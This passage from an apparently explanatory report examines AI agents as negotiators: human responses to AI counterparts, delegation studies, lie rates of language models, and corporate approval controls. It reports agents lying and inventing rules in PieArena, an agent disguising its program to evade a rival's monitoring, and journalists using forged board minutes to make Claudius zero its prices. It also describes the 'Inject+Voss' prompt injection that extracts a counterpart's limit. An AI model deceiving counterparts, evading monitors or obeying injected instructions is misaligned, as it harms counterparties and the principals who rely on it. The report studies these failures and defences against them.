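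People were more willing to accept an AI's offers when its points could go to a person, but they were not more generous. Refusing such an offer can hurt that person as well as the one who refuses, whereas refusing an AI that plays for nobody hurts only the one who refuses. Participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to infer that their decisions could affect others. The difference in acceptance is large, but it comes from only 26 people in each group.

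In Osaka, people knew that GPT-5.4 was not a person, and it also behaved differently from one, opening with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) removed the difference in behaviour by using only human players. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three, where any two could agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", and nobody could see their own label.

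In groups with both labels, players whom others saw labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human. People labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players also left the "AI" out of agreements slightly more often, but worse terms accounted for about 71% of the earnings gap, and the "AI" got less even when all three players agreed.

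In half the groups, the instructions described the AI as acting for another player who had handed over their decisions. This barely changed the gap, which was 16 pence per round for independent AI and 15 for delegates, though a small benefit remains possible. The Osaka result was similar, in that a human beneficiary did not raise people's offers. A company therefore can't count on better offers just because its agent says whom it represents.

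The experiment can't show why people offered less. They may have cared less about a machine's earnings or expected a machine to accept less. About 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the labels, which may have made the gap look smaller.

Neither of these games allowed conversation, which may change the result. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner. They cooperated 49% of the time without messages and 84% of the time after a single exchange of messages before the game. The higher rate was no lower than with a human partner who could also talk. The AI behaved much the same in every version, so the change came from the people. But cooperating and dividing money are different tasks, and a friendly exchange might not stop someone from making a low offer.

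A study of wholesale contracts by Chen and Huang (2026) also suggests that talk matters. According to Fu and colleagues, people who bought from a language model mostly got results similar to those of people who bought from other people. But the model won higher prices when the buyer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

Vaccaro and Curhan call the evidence on human and AI counterparts mixed. They propose keeping an agent's personality fixed and varying whether it negotiates with a person or another AI. This would show whether warmth earns as much trust from people as from AI agents, and whether people share as much information in return.

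### Advisor, coach or delegate

People can also use AI without handing over the negotiation. *Choose Your Agent*, introduced in the first section, used the same chip game as Qian and colleagues. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved without asking. Players chose each turn whether to use the help. Zhu and colleagues compared the 243 participants with the people who had played without AI in the earlier study.

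| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group's extra share of the possible surplus, compared with no AI | 0.6 points | 2.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Proposal turns on which people used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain from a trade proposed with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint gain from a trade proposed without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

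The remaining 21% wanted no AI at all, slightly more than wanted the delegate. But only groups with access to the delegate did significantly better than groups without AI, which captured 53.7% of the possible surplus. This result is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for having tested three kinds of help.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a "human filter". People changed 29% of the advisor's suggested offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed their own offer. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96% of the time. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged.

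But the filter can't be the whole explanation. Trades that people proposed with the advisor's help created nearly as much value as the delegate's trades, and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). Across all games, trades created about $179 more in the delegate games than in the advisor games, and about $158 of that difference came from trades that people had proposed without AI.

It is unclear why people made better proposals of their own in the delegate games. They may have learned from the larger trades that the agents proposed. Good players may also have been more likely to play for themselves when the alternative was to give up control. Finally, time pressure may have hurt players who asked for advice, because the AI took more than ten seconds of their one-minute turn to answer, which left them less time to think about the advice. This disadvantage would disappear in a supply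 negotiation that lasts days.

The delegate's benefits were also spread across the group. In games with the delegate, people who never used it for their proposals captured 21.8% of the group's possible surplus on average, compared with 20.1% for those who used it and 17.9% for people in games without AI. These differences could be due to chance or to who chose to use the delegate. But if they are real, people can benefit when others in their group delegate, which gives them less reason to do so themselves.

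Many participants cared about control, and one who preferred the advisor liked that "I still have full control". The researchers had not told anyone how well the AI played, and people who played a game themselves could not see what the delegate would have earned in it. Delegating meant giving up control for a gain that was small and hard to notice. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent prepares a move and makes it unless the person objects within a set time.

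The participants never knew whether an opponent's offer came from an AI, so the results don't include the penalty for being seen as an AI, which Godazgar and colleagues found lowered earnings by about 18%. Access to a delegate raised a player's own earnings by an estimated 16%. The games in the two experiments are too different to subtract one number from the other, but disclosing the AI's role could plausibly cancel much of what a person gains by delegating.

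### Trust and skill over time

People's caution may also make more sense in a lasting relationship than it did in this game. Offering to trade equal numbers of chips earns less than the best trade, but it can signal that a player means to be fair. Zhu and colleagues point out that such signals may help build trust, though this benefit has little chance to appear in a single session with at most nine turns per game. In the supply contract, a purchasing manager who softens the agent's demand may be protecting next year's renewal.

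Repeated contact alone did not remove the penalty for being an AI. Godazgar and colleagues kept each group together for ten rounds, and the gap between the labels did not clearly shrink. In Osaka, people learned over ten rounds to offer less and to accept more of the AI's unequal offers. But GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds, so these players gained experience with AI without building a relationship.

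An agent's behaviour may matter more than the number of meetings. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which language models overcame the penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or gave too much away. In another, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners over human ones. A supplier that is wary of the buyer's agent at first may therefore come to trust it if the agent keeps its promises.

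Trust doesn't guarantee that the two sides will understand each other better. People who work together for long develop shortcuts, so that "the usual terms" can replace a page of text. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested whether this also happens with AI. Participants spent 50 rounds with the same partner, without knowing whether it was a person or GPT-5, and took turns describing images for the other to identify. Pairs of people and pairs of models developed shared conventions, but mixed pairs did not. The partners had no conflicting interests, so bargaining could be harder still. A buyer's agent should probably spell out the delivery terms even in its tenth contract with the same human seller.

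It is less clear how relying on an agent affects a person's own skill. In *Choose Your Agent*, participants showed no sign of improving or tiring, since their results did not depend on whether a game came first, second or third. But they played for less than an hour, and there were too few groups to test whether using the delegate first affected how well people later played by hand. It could have helped them if they learned from its bold trades, or hurt them if they stopped thinking about the game.

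Within each game, people kept using AI for proposals at about the same rate but used it less and less to decide whether to accept an offer, so they did not come to leave everything to it, at least over three rounds. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, gives more reason for concern. In that study, people who got more AI help with taking notes engaged less with the material. A purchasing manager who has only watched an agent negotiate for several years might find it hard to judge whether its deals are any good. To find out, a company could have its managers negotiate a few contracts themselves each year and compare the results with the agent's.

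## Do AI negotiators deceive, and how easily are they deceived?

A manager judging an agent's deal also has to know which statements in the negotiation were true. The buyer's agent may have misled the supplier to get a low price, or the supplier may have misled the agent. Either side may also have written something false by accident.

### Secrets, bluffs, lies and mistakes

In the supply contract, the buyer would pay up to 100, because that is what the rival firm has quoted. Its agent can leave the supplier uninformed or misinformed in several ways:

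| What the agent does | What it might write | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds its reservation price | "I can't discuss our limit." | The limit is 100, and the agent claims nothing about it |
| Bluffs | "We won't pay more than 90." | It would pay up to 100 |
| States a falsehood | "Another firm has quoted us 85." | The other firm quoted 100 |
| Invents a detail by mistake | "Your March email promised free delivery." | No such email exists, and the agent had no plan to deceive |

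Negotiators generally accept secrets and expect some bluffing. A supplier who reads "we won't pay more than 90" will probably test it by asking for 93. A false quote from a competitor is harder to deal with, because the supplier can't check it and may cut its price to match. A hallucinated detail can do as much damage as a lie. For a time, the agent in Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

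An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. In Anthropic's contest between programming languages, one agent looked for neutral-sounding criteria that would favour its own language, and reminded itself in a private note "not to be seen as metric shopping". A supplier's agent could similarly suggest tying the price to a steel index that it expects to rise.

### How often agents lie

In PieArena, the benchmark based on business school cases, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for lies. This judge read the transcript together with the private instructions of both sides, which served as the facts. It counted a statement as a lie if the negotiator presented it as a concrete fact and it fell into one of three groups:

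- invented facts, such as a refusal from a boss or a legal requirement
- false claims about the negotiator's own outside option, budget or limits
- false claims about the rules of the case, such as which start dates are possible

Vague complaints like "the budget is tight" and mistakes in adding up one's own points did not count. The judge would probably count the bluff in the table above, because it contradicts the limit in the agent's instructions.

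The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages. A rate of 40% means four lies for every ten messages, not that 40% of deals involved a lie. A single message can contain several lies. The table shows nine of the 13 models, without the scaffold, in single encounters with other models. They negotiated three cases, one of which was about price alone.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, all cases | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Share of the surplus, all cases |
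|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 36 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 58% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 47 | 41% |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 35 | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 52% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 6 | 12 | 45% |

xAI's Grok models lied least overall, but even Grok 4 would tell about two lies in every three six-message negotiations.

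Some of the lies presented negotiable issues as closed. As a recruiter, Gemini 3 Pro told a candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited a job that rotated between locations, although the case allowed one subject to legal review. It also made up a rule that reserved longer vacations for vice presidents. Such a lie can reduce the total value of a deal as well as give the liar a larger share. Suppose the supplier's agent falsely says that its company never accepts small-volume contracts, and the buyer's agent believes it and concedes on payment too. The supplier then gets 40 points and the buyer gets none, whereas a good trade would have given each of them 30.

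The judge compared what the negotiators said with the facts, so its count of lies includes some honest mistakes. In the same negotiation, the candidate, played by Grok 4, said that a salary was $21,000 below the middle of the market range. According to the candidate's instructions, the gap was about $6,000. The judge counted this as a lie, though it may have been an arithmetic error.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The much newer Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, so better models have not eliminated the problem. The low rates of xAI's older models evidently don't guarantee low rates in its later ones. It is hard to say whether lying has become more or less common, because the simulation lasts a year and PieArena's negotiations last a few messages.

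### What pushes an agent towards deception

Most models lied more when price was the only issue, though Gemini 3 Pro lied less. OpenAI's o4-mini told about 6 lies per 100 messages in the cases with several issues and 47 in the price-only case. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent that can argue only about price has little to use except claims nobody can check, such as rising costs or a rival's quote. An agent that can also discuss payment and volume has something real to offer. Adding issues may therefore make agents more honest as well as making the negotiation more valuable.

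An agent can also deceive to get around an obstacle. In Anthropic's test of agents in conflict over programming languages, the agents' instructions did not mention deception or rivals. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 disguised a program too and later apologised to the other agents. Anthropic suggests that agents may take an instruction too literally and pursue it at the expense of everything else their user values. An agent told to "get the price below 90" might do the same in a negotiation.

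Training can teach an agent to deceive if it rewards only the result of the negotiation. Facebook's 2017 system, for example, learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to it. A developer could also subtract points for lies in simulated negotiations, where a judge can check the agent's statements against known facts. But the agent might then learn to tell lies that the judge misses, or to mislead with vague hints that don't count as lies.

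Agents that lie more seem to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent's share rose by 3.23 percentage points for each additional lie per message that it told compared with its counterpart, but no model lied nearly that often. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is 0.29 lies per message, which corresponds to about 0.9 percentage points, or less than €200 of the €20,000 surplus in the supply contract. The relationship is only a correlation, and GPT-5 got the largest share while lying less than GPT-5.2, which got only half.

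The scaffold was meant to improve planning, but adding it also changed how often models lied. The rate fell from 27 to 19 lies per 100 messages for Claude Opus 4.5 and rose from 33 to 46 for GPT-4.1. With the scaffold, both got a smaller share of the surplus, 50% instead of 54% for Opus and 43% instead of 48% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro lied somewhat less with the scaffold and got a slightly larger share. Lying less therefore did not consistently go with a smaller share, but the shares are hard to compare because the models' opponents had the scaffold too. A better test would give the same model the same case with and without an instruction to be truthful.

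*Project Swap*, Anthropic's book exchange, gives a rough idea of how much agents lose by showing restraint. Half of the 201 agents were instructed to be ruthless, and the other half were also to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading the agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. However, the result may not show how much agents would gain by lying, since ruthlessness is not the same as lying and the books were free.

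In a continuing relationship, being caught can cost more than any of these gains. Suppose the false quote of 85 lowers the buyer's price from 90 to 85, which saves the buyer 5 this year. If the supplier finds out and stops dealing with the buyer, then from next year the buyer loses the 10 a year it would have gained from the contract at 90. With an annual discount factor of 0.8, that loss is worth 40 today, so the lie pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in eight.

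A reputation won't provide this discipline if nobody notices the lies. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model rate how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business. GPT-5.2 got the highest rating, Gemini 3 Pro came close, and Grok 3 Mini, the most honest model, came last. This second judge was instructed to mark down clear deception, but it apparently had only the transcript, as a counterpart would, so it couldn't distinguish a polite agent that invented a company policy from one that followed a real policy.

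### Working out which source is lying

Anthropic tested whether its models can tell when a source is unreliable. A "listener" agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it can't observe. Four scripted scouts send it reports that partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter for the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might lie, but eventually a false report contradicts an honest one.

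Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. The first averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. The second drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the liar lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, and the ranking was the same in every scenario.

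A buyer's agent could use the same method on some of the supplier's claims. If the supplier writes that steel has gone up by 20%, the agent can check a published index and ask the rival firm. But it has no second source for how badly the supplier needs cash or what its lowest price is. The experiment doesn't cover claims like these, which are harder to check and often decide a negotiation.

Making agents more suspicious would create a different problem, because an agent that distrusts everyone won't believe one member of its group against an apparent consensus. In a second experiment, groups of four agents had to do this to choose correctly between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents held pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared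 with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

The same thing can happen in the supply contract. The supplier is telling the truth when it says its cash is tight. If the buyer's agent dismisses this as a tactic and insists on splitting every issue down the middle, each side gets 20 points instead of 30.

Anthropic concludes that its models understand in principle that sources have their own interests, but do not act on this unless prompted. A mandate could prompt the agent to do so, for example by telling it to treat a supplier's claims about other customers as unproven. The agent's record of the supplier could also list important claims along with the terms, so that at the renewal the agent can check last year's claim against the steel index.

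### Shops that gave away their stock

Customers can talk an agent into a bad deal without lying. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic employees persuaded Claudius, an agent running a shop, to give out many discount codes. Claudius then let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. It priced metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and selling them at a loss caused the steepest drop in the shop's value.

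But the same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, although employees tried hard to get it to misbehave. Its training had evidently prepared it better for dangerous requests than for requests that would lose the shop money. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. An assistant learns to help whoever is writing to it, and in a shop that is usually the customer rather than the principal whose money is at stake.

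Eagerness to please doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic recommended firmer instructions and regular reviews of how the business was doing. In the longer run, developers could train models on business decisions directly. Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, improved Claudius's tools after this first phase, and Anthropic says the improvements made Claudius more reliable.

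The shop that Anthropic later ran in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* did worse, ending more than $1,000 in debt. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's report from December 2025. This version had an AI supervisor, but the nearly 70 journalists who chatted with Claudius twice persuaded it to set every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away.

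Adding a supervisor did not help because the journalists could attack the supervisor's authority through the same conversation. A price floor in the checkout software would have worked because no message to Claudius could have changed it. The supplier's agent could likewise have a rule that a manager must approve any contract below 80 in a separate system.

The number of people trying also matters. If each of 70 journalists had a 3% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97⁷⁰, or about 88%. A company whose agent deals with hundreds of suppliers faces similar odds, and a trick that works once may spread. The journalists and the Anthropic employees were testing the shop for fun. Ordinary customers might try less hard, but they would also have more to gain.

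### Getting an agent to reveal its limit

An agent's instructions usually include its principal's reservation price, and they sit in the same stream of text as the counterpart's messages. In a prompt injection, the counterpart writes something that the model treats as an instruction from its own side. The model may then reveal its limit or strategy. Walsh explains that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, whereas language models learn to follow instructions.

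"Inject+Voss", the entry in the MIT competition that used this method, combined it with a technique from Chris Voss, a well-known writer on negotiation. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the injection got the other agent to reveal what it might offer. Whenever that agent proposed something worse, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" A supplier that used this combination on the buyer's agent would learn that the buyer can pay 100. It could then turn down 90 and keep asking that question until the price reached 99, which would cut the buyer's gain from 10 to 1.

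The question is harmless if the person asking doesn't know the other side's limit, since the answer may well be that there is no more room, but it becomes powerful once that person knows there is more room.

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% of agents in its counterparts' ratings, which kept it from winning overall. The ratings came from AI agents but correlated moderately with people's (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Someone selling a used car to a stranger might not care about a bad rating, but a supplier who hopes for a renewal should if the buyer finds out what happened.

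It is less clear how well defences work. MIT Sloan's account of the competition says that some agents gave away their final offers early, which suggests that others did not. NegoMate, the overall winner, guarded its analysis and still got the second-highest rating from its counterparts, so guarding secrets need not make an agent unpleasant to deal with. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not systematically test attacks against defences. The competition also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and newer models are probably harder to trick. Persistence can still work, as it did in the two-week study of agents with email accounts (described in the section on memory), where a researcher reworded his planted instructions until the agent obeyed.

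An instruction such as "never reveal the limit" relies on the model to rank it above conflicting instructions, and injections are designed to upset that ranking. A safer design keeps the limit out of the model's reach. The scaffold could store the limit of 100 and report only whether the agent may accept a particular offer. The supplier could still learn something from refusals by asking for 110, then 105, then 102, but it could learn the same from a human buyer. But an agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan its concessions as well, so a company could give it a target of 88 and an instruction to ask its manager before going above 92.

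### When the other side is a person

People may be harder than AI agents to trick with hidden instructions but easier to mislead with a plausible story. A job candidate may well stop asking for something if a recruiter's agent says the law forbids it. PieArena's lie rates come from talks between agents, so they don't show how often models lie to people or how often people believe them. GPT-5 told 29 lies per 100 messages in price-only talks with other models, and it may have used the same methods when bargaining with business students over price.

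Cicero's games against people suggest that skilful planning may be more dangerous than persuasive writing. "Therapist 2.0", which built rapport in the MIT competition to exploit what it learned, is more worrying, although it dealt only with other agents. A lonely or anxious person might reveal even more to a sympathetic listener, and the agent would not have to say anything false.

An agent can also exploit the person it works for, such as by steering purchases towards merchants that pay its developer a commission. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that no rule requires developers, or the companies that deploy agents, to disclose such conflicts of interest. Stanford HAI wants developers and deployers of consumer agents to have a legal duty of loyalty to users, especially in areas such as finance and health care.

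### Loyalty to the principal, honesty to the counterpart

An agent's duty of loyalty to the person it works for doesn't determine what it may do to the other side. In October 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to the matter, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to Colliander's summary of the report, the company wants to know how lawyers press their client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. It has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

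Lawyers are a useful comparison because their profession already distinguishes bluffing from lying. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side. A comment on the rules adds that what a client would accept as a settlement ordinarily doesn't count as such a fact. By this standard, the buyer's agent could write "we won't pay more than 90" but could not invent a quote of 85. The buyer couldn't authorise the lie, even in writing, because a client can't release a lawyer from this rule.

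There are reasons to hold agents to a stricter standard than lawyers. A developer that permits bluffing affects every negotiation its model conducts, while a lawyer's bluff affects one case. The developer may also have customers on both sides of a deal, so if the buyer and the supplier both use Claude, each is paying Anthropic for an agent that may deceive the other. And if people come to expect false statements from agents, they will stop believing true ones, including the supplier's remark about its cash that made a better contract possible.

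An honest agent can keep its limit private, because honesty doesn't require it to answer every question. If a supplier asks, it can say "I can't discuss our limit" and remain truthful. This addresses the usual objection to uniformly honest agents, which is that a supplier could exploit a model known to always answer truthfully just by asking for its limit.

An honest agent can protect a secret by declining to answer, but only if it also declines when the truth would help it. Suppose the supplier knows that the agent never lies and that the buyer's limit is 90, 95 or 100. If the limit is 90, the agent will want to say so, because the supplier will believe it and stop asking for more. The supplier can therefore rule out 90 when the agent declines to answer. An agent with a limit of 95 then has a reason to disclose it too, so that the supplier won't think it is 100. If the agent still declines,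 the supplier can conclude that the limit is 100.

The remaining disadvantage of honesty is that an honest agent can't bluff when its counterpart does. Judging by PieArena's figures, this disadvantage is small on average, perhaps one or two percent of the surplus, though the figures come from models that all lied to some extent. It could be larger in a one-time sale where price is the only issue. An honest agent can still be skeptical. If its counterpart claims to have a rival's quote, the agent can ask for evidence or ignore the claim.

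A developer might still fear losing customers to a competitor whose agents lie. Participants in *Project Deal* hardly noticed the difference between a strong agent and a weak one, so they would probably not notice a one percent advantage. But a company with thousands of contracts could measure it, and might ask for an agent that will bluff.

*Project Swap* compares AI agents with other professionals who act for clients. According to Colliander, it notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes a framework for testing how loyally an agent serves its user. A certificate based on loyalty alone could reward agents that lie, since inventing a quote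 of 85 would get the buyer a lower price. Examiners would also have to check what the agent told the supplier, as PieArena's judge did.

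## What authority do companies give AI negotiators, and who answers for the deals?

Companies have used AI negotiators for years without such certificates. They keep the risk down mostly by assigning the agents small, repetitive contracts and setting limits in advance. If an agent signs a bad deal anyway, contract law determines whether the company has to honour it.

### What companies let agents negotiate

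*Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a three-month pilot that Walmart began in Canada in early 2021. A chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods used in the stores, such as shopping carts. It asked for better payment terms and price discounts. In return, it could soften Walmart's right to terminate the contract or offer the supplier more business. The chatbot closed deals with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved Walmart 1.5%. By late 2022, after Walmart had expanded the program to three more countries, the chatbot was closing deals with 68% of suppliers and saving 3%.

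Other reports put the savings higher. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, from 2023, gives Walmart's average as 7% to 10%. But Pactum, which has an incentive to advertise high savings, gives 1% to 7% as typical for its customers, so the lower figures are probably more reliable.

Walmart now uses Pactum's agents to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the agents need no human approval when they agree on replenishment terms for low-margin goods that Walmart buys often.

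The software has changed since the pilot. MIT Sloan Management Review described the negotiation tools of 2023 as deterministic. Buyers programmed the acceptable trades beforehand, so the chatbot could not make a deal they didn't expect. Liang and Xu describe the agents that Pactum now supplies to Walmart as based on language models, so the early savings don't show how well the newer agents bargain.

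Recent figures come mostly from the vendor, Pactum. Its sales page, *Capture savings your team could never reach*, reports more than 50,000 negotiations for over 50 companies and $21 million in discounts. That is only about $420 per negotiation, not counting what the companies gained by paying later.

Paying later is often the agent's main goal, but it can reduce the two sides' combined surplus. Pactum calculates that taking ten more days to pay for $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million. This is in effect a loan from the suppliers, worth about $1.1 million a year to a buyer that can borrow at 4%. A small supplier may have to borrow at 12%. At those rates, paying €90,000 for the parts in the supply contract 30 days later would gain the buyer about €300 and cost the supplier about €890. The agent can make up for this by offering something in return, such as a larger order. But a company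 that counts only the extra days won't notice a combined loss.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, uses a chatbot mainly for inland transport. Maersk picks a haulier for each region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when the company needs the service. In FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Pactum's chief executive says these negotiations happen a couple of weeks before a ship reaches port and that the hauliers get guaranteed volume. MIT Sloan Management Review reports savings of 7% to 8% on $1 billion of yearly spending, but that figure includes online auctions, so the chatbot's contribution is unknown.

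According to Revilla and Saenz, a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement, and the company's AI negotiator got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The price result is one of the few findings from a continuing business relationship, but it covers only Maersk's side, and a haulier has less reason to stay each time its price falls.

Vodafone has used AI to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts, with people keeping the critical decisions. Revilla and Saenz report "significant savings" but give no figure. Vodafone's procurement chief, Ninian Wilson, explains the choice of contracts in Efficio's *AI in procurement*. The company signs 2,500 to 3,000 contracts a year and has a database of 30,000, so it knows where it usually makes concessions and can give an AI that information. Wilson would start with simple purchases and might not use the tools with strategic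 partners. He adds that suppliers already write their bids with AI, so negotiations are becoming exchanges between two AI systems.

So far, shopping agents have been allowed to buy more often than to haggle. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart announced profiles for customers' agents in October 2026. Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50 or $200. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Anthropic's Claude Duet, released in preview the same day, buys online only with the user's approval.

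Amazon blocks outside agents, including Meta's Muse, and sued Perplexity in 2025 over purchases made through its browser. A customer's permission may therefore not be enough, because the retailer also decides whether to let an agent in (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026). Haggling is more common in resale. On Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, the tool FishBargain bargains for individual sellers (Liang and Xu).

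| User | What the agent settles | Who approves | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Payment terms, discounts, termination and growth terms | Nobody for some routine goods | Savings of 3% by late 2022, or 7% to 10% in a 2023 report |
| Maersk | Inland transport | A human expert | Savings of 7% to 8%, including auctions |
| Vodafone | Maintenance and operations contracts | People, for critical decisions | Savings, without a figure |
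| Pactum's customers (vendor's figures) | Payment terms and discounts | Nobody within the customer's limits | $21 million in discounts |
| Walmart's shoppers | Purchases | The shopper, or nobody up to a spending limit | None so far |

Suppliers seem to like these systems. In Walmart's pilot, 83% of the suppliers that closed a deal spoke well of the chatbot, and Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in a later Walmart campaign preferred it to a human. But the pilot's interviews left out the third of suppliers that reached no deal. Many small suppliers had also never been able to negotiate with Walmart, so they may have been comparing the chatbot with a standard contract.

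### One offer and its checks

Companies use ordinary software to control which deals their AI agents may close. Pactum's customers, for example, set ranges and thresholds before a campaign starts, and anything outside them goes to a person. Liang and Xu deliberately left such safeguards out of their experiments, so the loss-making contracts they found show how an agent behaves without them.

Suppose the buyer in the supply contract needs 1,000 parts for the year, and prices are in euros per part. The rival firm has quoted €100. The buyer's agent may accept up to €92 by itself and must ask the purchasing manager about anything higher. The supplier writes that it could go down to €84 if the buyer takes 1,300 parts and pays within 30 days.

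| Check | Rule | Result for this offer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete terms | Price, quantity, payment date and duration all have a number | Pass: €84, 1,300 parts, 30 days, one year |
| Ranges | At most €92 a part; payment in 30 to 90 days | Pass |
| Profit | The contract must cost less than buying the needed parts from the rival | Fail: €109,200 instead of €100,000 |
| Spending cap | The agent may commit at most €500,000 this quarter | Pass: €380,000 so far, €489,200 with this contract |
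| Escalation | A contract longer than one year goes to the manager | Not needed |
| Log | Save the offer, the results and the versions of the model and mandate | Saved |

The price per part is the lowest yet, but the buyer would pay €9,200 more in total than the rival would charge for the parts the buyer needs. The software blocks the agent from accepting, so the agent offers €88 for 1,000 parts. The supplier asks for €89 and a two-year contract. This offer passes the profit check because it saves €11,000 a year, but it goes to the manager because of the contract's length. She rejects the second year because the rival may lower its price, and allows the agent to go up to €91 for one year. The two sides settle at €90.

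The profit check depends on the estimate of 1,000 parts. If the factory turned out to need all 1,300, the rejected offer would have saved €20,800. The check also can't value promises such as "priority treatment" in a shortage, so a company could send any contract that includes one to a person.

Human approval becomes harder as the number of negotiations grows. A chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. If a manager spent five minutes on each result, she would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. She would probably start approving deals without reading them. A company therefore has to approve most deals automatically and choose which ones a person should review.

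Suppliers can learn a fixed approval threshold. If the agent closes every deal under €92 within minutes but takes a day above that, a supplier that comes back each year will eventually offer €91.90. The company could counter this by also sending the manager a random sample of cheaper deals. The manager could also read the logs of those deals to check whether the agent got its price by inventing a competing quote.

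### Signed permissions and what they leave open

The supplier has to know whether the agent may commit the buyer at all, and checks inside the buyer's software don't prove that to the supplier. Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents, covers part of this by having each agent present an "Agent Card" that describes who runs it and what it can do. Since version 1.0 the card can carry a digital signature, which makes impersonation harder, as Albayaydh and Zhao note. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the text. But a genuine card doesn't show that the company has allowed its agent to spend €90,000.

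Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, adds signed permissions that it calls mandates, a narrower use of the term than the goals and limits an agent receives from its principal. If the user is present, the merchant and then the user sign a list of the items and their price. If the user will be away, she signs an instruction in advance specifying what the agent may buy, under which conditions and until when. A further record shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. If the user later disputes the payment, these records show what she approved.

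For the supply contract, the manager could sign a permission to buy 1,000 parts for at most €92,000 before the end of March. The records would then prove that a purchase at €91,900 was allowed, but not that the price was good, that the supplier had told the truth about its steel costs, or that anyone had promised priority in a shortage. All of this happens in the conversation, which the parties have to store separately.

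A signed permission with a price ceiling also reveals the agent's limit to any supplier that can read it. The buyer could show the permission only to its bank until the price is settled, or sign a new one for the final price.

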